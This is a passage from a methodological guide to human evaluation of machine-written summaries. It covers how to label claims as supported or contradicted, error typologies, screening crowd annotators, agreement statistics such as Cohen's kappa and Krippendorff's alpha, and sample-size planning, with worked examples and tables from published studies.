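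The opposite problem is that Pyramid scores, like unweighted precision, give no credit for facts outside the references, whether they are useful, trivial or false. DUC's old coverage procedure partly addressed this by having judges rate whether a candidate sentence that matched nothing in the reference contained important information. Researchers who use SCUs or ACUs could similarly check each unmatched fact against the source to judge whether it is true and belongs in the summary.

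## Judging factuality and contradiction

To calculate accuracy, the share of a candidate's facts that are correct, somebody has to decide which facts those are. Annotators do this in four steps, and researchers need rules for each step before the work begins:

1. Split the summary into claims, each small enough to be true or false as a whole.
2. Name the evidence that annotators may use.
3. Label each claim by comparing it with that evidence.
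4. Grade how serious each error is.

The evidence annotators may use determines what the study measures. If they may use only the source, they are judging whether the summary is faithful to it, not whether the summary is true. They would therefore mark a summary down for correcting a mistake in the source, but not for repeating it.

Four labels cover most claims:

- Supported: a careful reader of the evidence would conclude that the claim is true.
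- Contradicted: the claim and the evidence cannot both be true.
- Not found: the evidence does not settle the claim either way.
- Contradicted elsewhere in the summary: the claim conflicts with another claim in the same text.

The Alder candidate makes six different claims, which an annotator with only the source would label like this:

| Claim | Evidence in the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on Monday | The same | Supported |
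| Inspectors found cracks in two cables | The same | Supported |
| Nobody was hurt | The same | Supported |
| The bridge opened in 1962 | The same | Supported |
| Repairs will take six months | Six weeks | Contradicted |
| The mayor has resigned | None | Not found |

The split loses the order of events. In the candidate, the bridge closed *after* inspectors found the cracks, but the source lists the two events without giving their order. A strict annotator could make the order a seventh claim and label it "not found". Most readers would accept it as an obvious inference, so the protocol should specify how much inference is allowed.

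The fourth label can apply alongside any of the others. If the candidate also mentioned "the six-week repairs", the source would support that claim, but it would conflict with "six months". A reader without the source could tell that one of the two was wrong, but not which. A single sentence can also contradict itself. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model's claim that Myanmar had the second-highest number of people missing after an earthquake, and that this number equalled the total for all affected countries.

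Some sentences are too garbled to label. In the pilot for *FEQA* (2020), a study of faithfulness in machine summaries, crowd workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences. The study therefore had workers decide first whether a sentence made sense and only then whether it was faithful. If they judged it unfaithful, they recorded whether the information was absent from the source or contradicted it.

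Severity is a separate judgement because it depends on how people will use the summary. In the Alder candidate, the wrong repair time is the worse error for a commuter, but the mayor's resignation is worse for a newspaper.

### What merging two labels hides

Researchers often merge "contradicted" and "not found" into one category, such as "unsupported" or "hallucinated". The Alder candidate's two errors then count as the same kind, although an editor could correct "six months" from the source but would have to delete the claim about the mayor or look for other evidence.

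Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, kept the two apart. Two experts checked 204 short texts that language models had written from lists of facts. One list, for example, placed Karlsruhe in Germany, and a model wrote "Karlsruhe, Israel", which is a contradiction. The table gives the errors per 100 input facts for one model trained in three ways. ("Cycle training" alternates between turning facts into text and text back into facts.)

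| Training | Contradictions | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 8.05 | 14.84 |
| 100 examples and cycle training | 0.49 | 2.57 |
| All available examples | 2.08 | 11.48 |

On one of the four datasets, merging contradictions and additions into a single figure would have hidden a difference in ranking. The fully trained model made no contradictions but 14.71 additions, while the cycle-trained model made 1.96 contradictions and 8.82 additions, which gives it the lower total despite having more contradictions. With only about 17 texts per model and dataset, 1.96 probably represents a single error, so the example shows that the two labels can rank models differently, but not which model is better.

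The experts had a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.74 on contradictions and 0.69 on additions, so trained people can tell the two apart fairly reliably. Researchers who record only a combined count would have to repeat the work to separate them later.

### When sources disagree

When a summary covers several documents, the sources may also contradict each other. Suppose a second report on the Alder bridge gives eight weeks for the repairs. The claim "Repairs will take six weeks" is now supported by one report and contradicted by the other, and annotators without a rule for such conflicts will go by whichever report they read first.

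Following the majority of sources is risky because several news articles may repeat the same agency report. It is better to rank the sources in advance, for example by putting a later official notice above an earlier news story. If no ranking is possible, annotators can use a fifth label, "disputed". A summary that attributes the figure ("six weeks, according to the city") should count as supported if the city gave that figure.

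A source can also contain two versions of the same fact. If a patient corrects something she told the doctor earlier, a summary that keeps the first version is wrong even though her earlier words appear to support it. Annotators of conversations therefore need a rule that later corrections replace earlier statements.

### Counting contradictions in sports reports

For years, researchers have counted supported and contradicted facts to evaluate programs that write sports reports from tables of statistics. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes an early example from 2017. Wiseman and colleagues showed people single sentences and asked how many facts the game data supported and how many it contradicted. Others soon adopted the method.

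Gong, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Table-to-Text Generation with Effective Hierarchical Encoder on Three Dimensions*, applied it to reports on 30 basketball games. Three graduates who knew the sport checked four sentences per report. The table gives the average counts per sentence, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Writer | Supported | Contradicted | Share contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
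| Human | 3.48 | 0.19 | 5% |
| Fixed template | 7.83 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Wiseman and colleagues' model | 3.91 | 1.23 | 24% |
| Puduppully and colleagues' model | 5.15 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Gong and colleagues' model | 3.63 | 0.44 | 11% |

Gong and colleagues were surprised by the errors in the human reports. When they checked, they found that the writers had occasionally given the wrong shooting percentage or points difference between the teams. The human figure is better read as the error rate of ordinary journalism than as the lower bound they suggest, because the template, which copies numbers straight from the table, made no errors.

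These two counts omit claims that the table neither supports nor contradicts. In a separate sample of 100 human-written reports, 56.7 percent contained statements that depended on earlier games, such as a player's second strong performance in three games. An annotator with the statistics for only one game can't count such a statement as either supported or contradicted, so invented claims about earlier games could go unrecorded.

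*Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method. It presents a system that prompts a language model to break large tables into smaller ones before writing a report. Three annotators counted facts in whole reports on three sports. Each cell gives supported facts first and contradicted facts second.

| Sport | Human reports | Tree-of-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Badminton | 3.78 / 0.78 | 8.22 / 1.00 |
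| Basketball | 9.00 / 0.44 | 13.33 / 0.44 |
| Baseball | 6.67 / 0.33 | 7.11 / 0.89 |

In badminton, the human writers made fewer contradicted statements per report than the system, but a larger share of their counted facts were contradicted (17 percent, against 11 percent for the system). Reporting only the number of contradictions therefore favours writers who include few facts.

The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, but there are reasons to treat their counts with caution. Ten matches per sport and three annotators should give 30 judgements per system, yet every published average is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests there were only nine judgements. If so, the annotators counted seven contradictions in total in the human badminton reports. The counts also look low. In the system's average baseball report, software found about 80 facts that matched the tables,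 while the annotators counted about seven. Perhaps they counted in larger units or checked only part of each report, but they may also have missed many facts and contradictions.

When a reporter's account conflicts with the table, the reporter may have watched the match and the error may be in the table. Researchers need to check the disputed facts against another source before making claims about human mistakes.

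### Marking errors in the text

A count doesn't show where the errors are. Thomson and Reiter had annotators mark the exact words that were wrong, put each error into a category and supply a correction. Three crowd workers each marked 21 machine-written basketball stories, which averaged 289 words. The researchers then combined the three versions by majority opinion. The result was 418 errors, about 20 per story:

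| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Incorrect number | 184 |
| Incorrect name, including places and days | 105 |
| Incorrect word | 80 |
| Misleading in context | 19 |
| Not checkable | 6 |
| Other | 3 |
| No majority | 21 |

A summary makes a context error if, for example, it says that a player "added 15 points" directly after a sentence about the opposing team. The number is right, but readers will assume that he played for the wrong side. An annotator who splits the text into isolated claims could easily miss this.

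Annotators can often mark the errors in a sentence in more than one way. Suppose a story says Lou Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds, but he had 14 and 1, and the figures belong to another player, Solomon Hill. An annotator can mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the version with the fewest errors. Without such a rule, two annotators who understood the mistake equally well could report different totals.

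They also dropped some linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", because annotators struggled with them in pilots. A glossary did not help much, because people who thought they knew a word had no reason to look it up. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" has two players or three.

Researchers have since adapted this scheme. *Generation Challenges* (2021) reports on a competition for other ways to find the errors in such texts. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) replaced the "not checkable" category with "addition", which covers words that depart from the input. Their annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.622.

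Onderková and colleagues had crowd workers check 3,000 short claims that language models made about Wikipedia tables. The workers marked 795 passages as incorrect (contradicted by the table), 195 as not checkable, 234 as misleading and 239 as having another problem, such as bad style. Contradictions were about four times as common as uncheckable claims, whereas Wang and colleagues found more additions than contradictions. Readers can therefore infer little about the mix of errors in one task from a merged error rate in another.

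The workers sometimes used "incorrect" and "misleading" interchangeably, so the researchers combined the two labels when they compared subject areas. If annotators in a pilot cannot tell two labels apart, researchers should redefine them or drop one.

Marked passages are also used as training data. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes RAGTruth, a 2024 collection with word-level marks for several tasks, including summarization. Its creators found that a model trained on these marks detects errors much better than one that was only prompted.

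### Two typologies for summaries

Much of the vocabulary that summarization researchers use for errors comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). A hallucination is any passage that the source does not support. It is intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere.

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe where the wrong material came from, which may help a developer find the cause. A reader who wants to know whether to believe a claim needs the labels "contradicted" and "not found", which divide the errors differently. One of the paper's examples is an article about the politician Zac Goldsmith. A summary that called him "Nigel Goldsmith" contradicted the article, but the hallucination was extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article. Another summary called him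 a "former London mayoral candidate". This hallucination was intrinsic because it reused terms from the article, but the article did not settle whether he had ever stood before.

Three trained annotators judged each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 500 written by journalists and the rest by four systems. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. These rates are out of date, since the systems date from 2017 to 2019, but the terms are still used.

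Pagnoni and colleagues developed a finer typology for *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a collection of 2,250 summaries with human labels. It has seven categories, shown here with invented errors about the Alder bridge:

| Category | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Inspectors repaired cracks in two cables | They found them |
| Entity | Police found cracks in two cables | It was inspectors |
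| Circumstance | Repairs will take six months | They will take six weeks |
| Coreference | Inspectors found cracks. They will take six weeks | "They" should mean the repairs |
| Discourse link | The bridge closed because repairs are expensive | The source gives no such reason |
| Out of article | The mayor has resigned | The source does not mention a mayor |
| Grammar | Repairs six will weeks | The meaning is unclear |

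Not every study needs all seven error categories. *FRSUM* (2022), which used them to compare two summarization models, merged coreference, discourse link and grammar errors because they were rare. But rare categories can be informative. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022), three automatic checkers generally did worst on discourse errors, so human judges may need to check for these themselves.

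### Five clinicians and 57 consultations

The 2022 study of clinical notes by Moramarco and colleagues puts most of these decisions into practice. It used 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each, and the doctor in each one wrote a note. Ten versions of a language model also produced notes from automatic transcripts. Five general practitioners with at least three years' experience each judged five notes per consultation, in shuffled order: the doctor's own and four written by machine. They did not know that any of the notes were human.

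For each of 57 consultations, five evaluators each listened to the recording and took notes, then corrected five candidate notes until they were accurate and relevant. This produced 1,425 corrected notes. The evaluators listed incorrect statements, which had at least one factual error compared with the recording, separately from omissions, which were medical facts that belonged in the note but were missing. They ticked a box to mark an error as "critical" if it could lead to medico-legal liability.

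| Average per note | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length in sentences | 16.9 | 21.5 |

Machine notes were longer, but they also had more than twice as many incorrect statements per sentence as the human notes. These averages count critical and minor errors together, so they do not show which notes were more dangerous.

Correction time is a poor measure of how serious an error is, because a doctor can delete a dangerous error in a second. It had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the number of omissions but only 0.60 with the number of incorrect statements, probably because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a wrong one.

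The evaluators agreed only modestly on the number of errors, with alphas of 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. They also often chose different passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the words they copied was 0.43 for incorrect statements and 0.27 for omissions. Omissions are harder to agree on because evaluators must judge whether the missing fact was important enough to include, as well as whether it is true.

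Because the evaluators had found errors in the human-written notes, the researchers asked a senior clinician to review two of those notes. In one, the clinician agreed with the evaluators. The doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when the patient had mentioned only one child. The doctor had also described the patient's own vomit as "bilious", a word the patient never used, though clinicians may write it out of habit. The clinician found nothing wrong with the other note, where the evaluators had marked conditions that the doctor had inferred and the patient had not stated. These inferences count as errors only if the protocol limits notes to what the patient said.

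The evaluators could also comment on other problems. The researchers sorted the comments on machine notes by type, and the table gives most of the counts:

| Issue | Comments |
|---|---|
| Repetition | 93 |
| General omission | 57 |
| Statements in the wrong order | 38 |
| Incorrect statement | 34 |
| Contradiction | 25 |
| Symptom reported as fact though the patient never confirmed it | 18 |
| Hallucination | 17 |
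| Misleading statement | 9 |
| Unfamiliar abbreviation | 7 |
| Omission of an important negative, such as "no fever" | 5 |
| Patient's correction ignored | 4 |

One note recorded both no family history of bowel problems and a father with colon cancer. Moramarco and colleagues think such contradictions arose because the models followed the order of the conversation, in which facts about the same subject may come up minutes apart.

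The comments are useful for finding kinds of error but not for estimating how common they are. Evaluators listed an average of 3.9 incorrect statements per judgement across 1,140 judgements of machine notes, or about 4,400 in total, yet only 34 comments concern incorrect statements. Evaluators had already recorded those errors in a separate list, but they had no such list for repetition.

### Source only, or outside evidence as well

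Researchers disagree about whether a true fact that is missing from the source counts as an error in a summary. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, because good writers draw on background knowledge. Thomson and Reiter also prefer to check claims against the real world. They give the example of a table that records a home game for the Memphis team but not the city. If annotators check only against the table, "in Memphis" is always an error, but if they check against the real world, it is an error only in the rare case that a home game is played elsewhere. Thomson and Reiter argue that real-world checking is closer to what users want and easier for experts, who need not check whether a fact they know is also in the data.

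Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose, while models more often invent it. The table gives the scores from their source-only test, averaged over four automatic fact-checkers. A score is roughly the share of a summary's claims that the source supports.

| Texts | Human references | Average of five models |
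|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Science news | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| News articles on one event | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| European Union laws | 0.850 | 0.787 |

The human scores on science news recovered once the checkers could also search the web, which is good evidence that the source-only rule was unfair on that dataset. It is weaker evidence for the general argument, because the human references led on the other four datasets even under that rule. The checkers were all programs running on GPT-5.4, and nobody has shown that human annotators would label the additions the same way.

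The models' prompts explain much of the pattern. The prompts for four of the five datasets, all but science news, forbade information that was not in the source. Even a true addition breaks this instruction, so it is right to check these summaries only against the source. A lawyer who reads a summary of a law needs to know what is in that law. For a private consultation, there may be no outside evidence to check against.

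Source-only checks are also easier to repeat, since the source stays the same while search results change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the web may have little on some of their texts, such as Chinese fiction, so a true claim can fail because no page confirms it.

Researchers can measure both faithfulness and factuality in two passes. Annotators first label every claim against the source, then look for outside evidence on those labelled "not found". Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) did this in *Hallucinated but Factual!* for names and other entities in 800 machine summaries. When an entity was missing from the source, they searched for outside evidence and tagged the entity as factual or non-factual. In the Alder candidate, only the mayor's resignation would need a search. If it were true, faithfulness would stay at 4/6 and factuality would rise to 5/6. If the source might be out of date,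 annotators should also search for evidence on the contradicted claims, because the repair time may really have grown to six months.

### Errors that annotators miss

All these methods assume that annotators notice the errors. Thomson and Reiter tested this by giving applicants a story with known errors and admitting those who found at least 70 percent. Ten of the 18 applicants made no effort, and four of the eight who tried failed.

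Majority voting can discard real errors. Suppose three annotators each find 70 percent of the errors independently. At least two of them will find about 78 percent, so a majority rule loses the other 22 percent, whereas at least one of them will find about 97 percent. In practice, the gain from keeping every mark is smaller because annotators tend to miss the same difficult errors. It is still safer to keep every mark and have someone review those that only one annotator made than to delete them automatically.

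Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research by Min and colleagues, which found that standard annotation procedures underestimated error rates in multilingual summaries. In their own case study, Liu and colleagues asked five current models to write an abstract of their paper and found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Such errors can be small. Claude's abstract gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven and named the wrong agreement statistic. Annotators would catch these only by comparing each detail with a long and technical source.

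Careful checkers can also flag too many errors. One of the eight errors is Gemini's statement that models' preference for their own output inflates their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers count it as false because, in their account, the bias affects coherence and conciseness. But in their results, letting models judge themselves narrowed the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness for all five models, so the statement seems at least partly right. If people can mislabel a claim about their own paper, each label needs a quotation from the evidence so that someone else can check it.

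Researchers can estimate how many errors their annotators miss by planting errors in some of the summaries. If annotators find 14 of 20 planted errors and 35 real ones, there are probably about 50 real errors in total. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. For current models, changing "six weeks" to "six months" is a fair test, but a nonsensical change would be too easy to spot.

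## Annotators, agreement and sample size

Researchers can plant errors to test annotators who have already started work. They can also prevent some missed errors earlier by hiring people who can answer the question.

### Who can judge what

Most fluent speakers of a language can judge fluency, coherence and repetition. Checking facts in a general text takes more care but little special knowledge. Training and an entrance test help with this checking. The studies of atomic content units and basketball stories both admitted only crowd workers who had passed an entrance test.

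Some questions need domain experts. A crowd worker can see that a clinical note omits a symptom, but a clinician has to judge whether the omission matters. Who should judge which facts are important also depends on the intended readers. A bridge engineer and a commuter would pick different facts from the Alder report, and the engineer's choice is no better if the summary is for commuters.

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other. In SummEval, they agreed less than the crowd workers until they revised their scores. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) asked three researchers in text generation to rate how well 40 summaries captured the most important information. Cohen's kappa between pairs of researchers reached only 0.27, while the best pair of screened crowd workers reached 0.55. The comparison favors the workers, because there were 12 of them and the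 best pair was picked from 66, while the researchers formed only three pairs.

### Keeping 12 workers out of 200

Zhang and colleagues screened 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, in four rounds of 50, to find a pool of reliable annotators before paying for any real annotation.

| Stage | What it required | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A US location, more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent | 200 |
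| Qualification | Training, then yes/no judgements of three summaries on six dimensions | 26 |
| Endurance | Ratings of 40 summaries from 1 to 10, about an hour's work | 12 |

The training defined each dimension with good and bad examples, and workers had to restate the instructions in their own words. The researchers then compared the workers' answers with their own. They also put an attention check in the last document, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Although every worker had an approval rate of at least 99 percent, 62 of the 200 failed the check. Only those who passed it and made at most one mistake continued.

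The endurance stage removed only people who didn't finish it, regardless of the quality of their ratings. Seven of the 26 never started it, and seven more gave up. One worker who finished had submitted most of their ratings in less time than it takes to read the articles. Excluding this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

The screening cost $514 including platform fees, or about $43 for each worker kept. The total includes full pay for all 26 people in the second stage, so the actual bill may have been lower. The total excludes the researchers' time.

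Zhang and colleagues then gave all 12 a new task, and eight completed it. They compared 120 candidate summaries with references, scoring from 1 to 5 how much of each text's information was in the other. Other groups did the same task:

| Annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| 8 workers who passed the screening | 0.53 |
| 8 workers from CloudResearch, a service that finds reliable annotators | 0.51 |
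| 276 workers who met only the entry requirements | 0.08 |
| The 276, combined into groups of five by taking the median score | 0.19 |
| The 276, after a statistical filter removed about four in five of them | 0.38 |

Screening annotators first therefore worked better than filtering the data afterwards. A stricter filter raised alpha to 0.75 but left only 18 of the 30 sets of summaries with any scores.

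High agreement did not make the scores correct. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers, 0.10 for the filtered workers and 0.83 for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues warn that their screening does not guarantee correct scores and suggest adding a separate check for correctness.

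The correlation between crowd workers and experts is 0.03, but its confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide for a firm conclusion about how well they match. About ten answers would give an interval this wide. With 50 independent answers and the same correlation, it would run from about −0.25 to 0.31, which would be fairly strong evidence of a poor match.

Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Agreement is necessary for a trustworthy labelling scheme, but not sufficient. To check correctness, researchers need some items whose answers they have established independently.

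### Calculating kappa and alpha

Two annotators who label at random will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items that both annotators label the same way. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no". Kappa has the same scale as alpha, and both are negative when agreement is worse than chance.

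Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries as fluent or not, and disagree on ten. Each of them says "no" to five of those ten. The result depends on how the other 90 labels divide:

| | Nearly all fluent | Half fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 90 | 45 |
| Both say "no" | 0 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 |
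| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the study, whichever items they belong to. In the first column above, the pool has 190 "yes" labels and 10 "no" labels, so two labels drawn at random differ with a probability of 0.0955. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.0955, or −0.05. In the second column it is 0.80.

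When two annotators label every item, alpha and kappa are close but not identical (−0.047 and −0.053 in the first column), because alpha pools all the labels and adjusts for the size of the pool. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes them as equivalent in this case.

Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skip items, and it can count small disagreements less than large ones. For ratings, researchers often use the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of disagreements, but only between two annotators. Weighting can change the result considerably. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search in engineering documents, two people graded relevance as 0, 1 or 2. Their kappa was 0.51 unweighted and 0.69 with squared differences.

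### When nearly all labels are the same

Current summaries are nearly always fluent, as in the first column of the fluency example. Artstein and Poesio give a similar case in which 95 percent of items belong in one category, so 90 percent agreement is worse than chance.

A kappa of −0.05 does not prove that the annotators were careless. If all 100 summaries were fluent, each annotator was right 95 percent of the time. But the two never marked the same summary as not fluent, so the study provides no evidence that they can recognise a summary that isn't. The low kappa is therefore a reason for concern if the researchers want to find bad summaries.

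Lopsided labels also affect kappa in real comparisons. In the engineering study, one pair of annotators agreed on 76.7 percent of items and another on 77.2 percent, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 52 percent for the first pair and 64 percent for the second, so the second pair's labels must have been more concentrated in one category.

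Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. One, called S, treats all categories as equally likely, so it is 0.80 in both columns of the fluency example. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. Adding three unused categories to the form would raise it from 0.80 to 0.88. Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable for lopsided labels, is 0.89 in the first column and 0.80 in the second. The first value is high even though the two annotators never agreed on a "no" in that column.

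Publishing the counts, or calculating agreement separately for each label, is more informative. The other annotator matched 180 (95 percent) of the 190 "yes" labels in the first column, but none of the ten "no" labels. Researchers can also test agreement on a set with more disfluent summaries, though the result will apply to that set and not to the usual mix.

Kappa also depends on whether the annotators are equally strict, a problem that Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) discuss as "bias" in *The Kappa Statistic*. Suppose one annotator gave all ten "no" labels. The two would still disagree on ten summaries, but kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0 because annotators who differ in strictness have lower expected agreement.

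No single threshold separates good agreement from bad. Many studies describe a kappa or alpha as "moderate" or "substantial" on a scale from 1977, but James notes that its cut-off points are not universally accepted, and recommends publishing a confidence interval with every coefficient. Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, agreement rose when annotators compared only very different systems, but not when they compared only the best ones. A low alpha among several strong systems may therefore mean that their outputs are hard to tell apart.

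### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement has at least three causes, shown here with the Alder candidate:

- **Careless error:** one annotator overlooks "six months" and marks the repair time as correct.
- **Unclear instructions:** one annotator lowers the fluency score for the repeated closure and another lowers the relevance score, because the form does not specify where repetition belongs.
- **Difference of opinion:** one annotator thinks the cost of the repairs is essential, and another thinks it is a detail.

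Artstein argues, in a chapter on annotation, that a single agreement coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items, and that researchers should use agreement studies to explore such patterns. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports disagreement beneath the overall figures in three collections of human ratings: for every criterion, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus.

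Researchers can often find the cause of a disagreement by showing the two annotators the case on which they differ. Someone who made a careless error will usually correct it at once. If the instructions are unclear, the two will point to the same sentence in them and interpret it differently. If they interpret it the same way and still disagree, they have a difference of opinion. Researchers can also repeat some items a few days later, since careless annotators will often contradict their earlier answers, while those with settled opinions will mostly repeat them. Working times can help identify carelessness too, as with the worker who rated articles faster than anyone could read them. But when Zhang and colleagues removed fast workers and those who had done fewer than three sets from the group of 276, alpha hardly changed.

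Each cause of disagreement needs a different response. Researchers should correct careless errors or exclude the annotator. If the instructions are unclear, they should rewrite them and repeat the affected judgements, because an average of "fluency" scores from people who understood the word differently has no clear meaning. They should keep genuine differences of opinion in the data, because forcing annotators to agree on whether the cost matters would raise alpha but hide that readers differ.

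Annotators can disagree widely without making systems' average scores unstable. For *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had crowd workers judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four from different systems and one human reference. Some workers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and others ranked an article's five summaries. Steen and Markert then split the judgements at random 1,000 times into two halves with no annotators or documents in common, and each time calculated the correlation between the systems' average scores in the two halves.

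| Question and method | Alpha | Average correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Individual judgements agreed poorly, but system averages were nearly the same in both halves, partly because the systems were far apart, with average coherence scores from 3.52 to 5.25. A high correlation between halves doesn't mean every difference is reliable, since the study could not distinguish the human references (4.33) from the third-best system (4.17).

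Ranking worked better for coherence, but rating worked better for repetition, where most summaries got the top score and a ranking without ties was often arbitrary.

### When 300 judgements are not 300 opinions

A study with 100 documents and three annotators per document collects 300 judgements of each system. Standard significance tests, such as the t-test, treat these as 300 independent observations, but judgements of the same document, or by the same annotator, can be related.

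Judgements of the same document tend to be correlated. If an article is confusing, a system may summarize it badly, and all three annotators will notice. The second and third judgements then add little information about how the system performs on other articles.

Judgements by the same person are also correlated. General strictness does little harm if each annotator judges both systems, because it lowers both scores and cancels out in the difference. Personal preference does not cancel out, so if one annotator likes system A's short sentences, that affects all 100 of their comparisons.

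Steen and Markert measured the effect by simulating studies in which the systems were equally good, using the variation they had found among their own annotators and documents. A test at the 5 percent level should show a difference in about 5 percent of such studies. When the same three annotators judged all 100 documents, the usual tests showed a difference in about 40 percent. With 60 annotators, the error rate was still about 3 percentage points too high.

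They suggest two remedies. One is a mixed-effects model, which estimates separately how much scores vary with the system, the annotator and the document. The other is to plan the study in blocks. Their own study had 20 blocks, each with five documents and three annotators, and no annotator worked on more than one block. Averaging the scores within each block gives 20 independent results, which can be analysed with a simple statistical test. This design is impossible if crowd workers can judge as many summaries as they like.

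Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found the same problem in data on toxic and unsafe language. In one dataset, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. The researchers needed 500 labels to detect a simulated difference in accuracy between two models when they ignored this batching, but 2,500 when they accounted for it.

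### More documents or more annotators per document

With a fixed budget, a study can cover many documents once or fewer documents several times. Suppose an annotator always judges both systems' summaries of a document, and let N be the number of documents and K the number of annotators for each. If no annotator has a lasting preference for one system, the variance (squared standard error) of the average difference is:

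variance = V₁/N + V₂/(N × K)

V₁ is how much the real difference between the systems varies from document to document, and V₂ is how much annotators vary when they judge the same document. Adding documents reduces both terms, while adding annotators per document reduces only the second.

If V₁ and V₂ are both 0.5, then 300 documents with one annotator each give a variance of 0.0033. Using the 300 comparisons on 100 documents with three annotators each gives 0.0067. This is the same variance as 150 documents with one annotator each, which would take only half as many comparisons.

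Using both real and simulated data, Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of judgements, giving each annotator a separate set of documents always had more statistical power than having several annotators judge the same set. The advantage was greatest in small studies. They therefore advise against repeated judgements when the only aim is to compare systems.

Repeats are still useful for other purposes. Researchers can't measure agreement without them, so it makes sense to have several annotators judge a small shared portion of the documents. Repeats are also needed for a reliable score on each individual summary, for instance to test an automatic measure. And if somebody must spend an hour writing a checklist for each new document, a second annotator on the same document may be a better use of the budget.

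Several newer studies appear to support the opposite advice. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that making the best use of a budget of up to 1,000 labels usually took more than ten ratings per item.

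Unlike summary evaluations, these studies test which of two models better predicts how people respond to a text, such as a comment that only some find offensive. The models are compared against the human responses, so having few raters per item makes the comparison less precise and hides the difference between the models. When people rate summaries, their average score is the result, and errors in single ratings even out across documents. Korn and Welty (2026) similarly write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the research for Google, that it is generally better to add items when measuring agreement with a majority vote and raters when capturing the range of opinion. The budget of 1,000 is also optimistic, because the 2025 simulations did not account for people who label many items.

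### How many documents are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent, with a significance level of 5 percent. For two systems that summarize the same documents, the number of documents needed is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation of the paired difference, which is one system's score minus the other's on the same document. The average of n such differences has a standard error of SD/√n. This average is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For it to reach that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold.

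With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes (2.8/0.2)², or 196, documents. Halving the difference quadruples the number of documents, so detecting 0.1 points takes 784.
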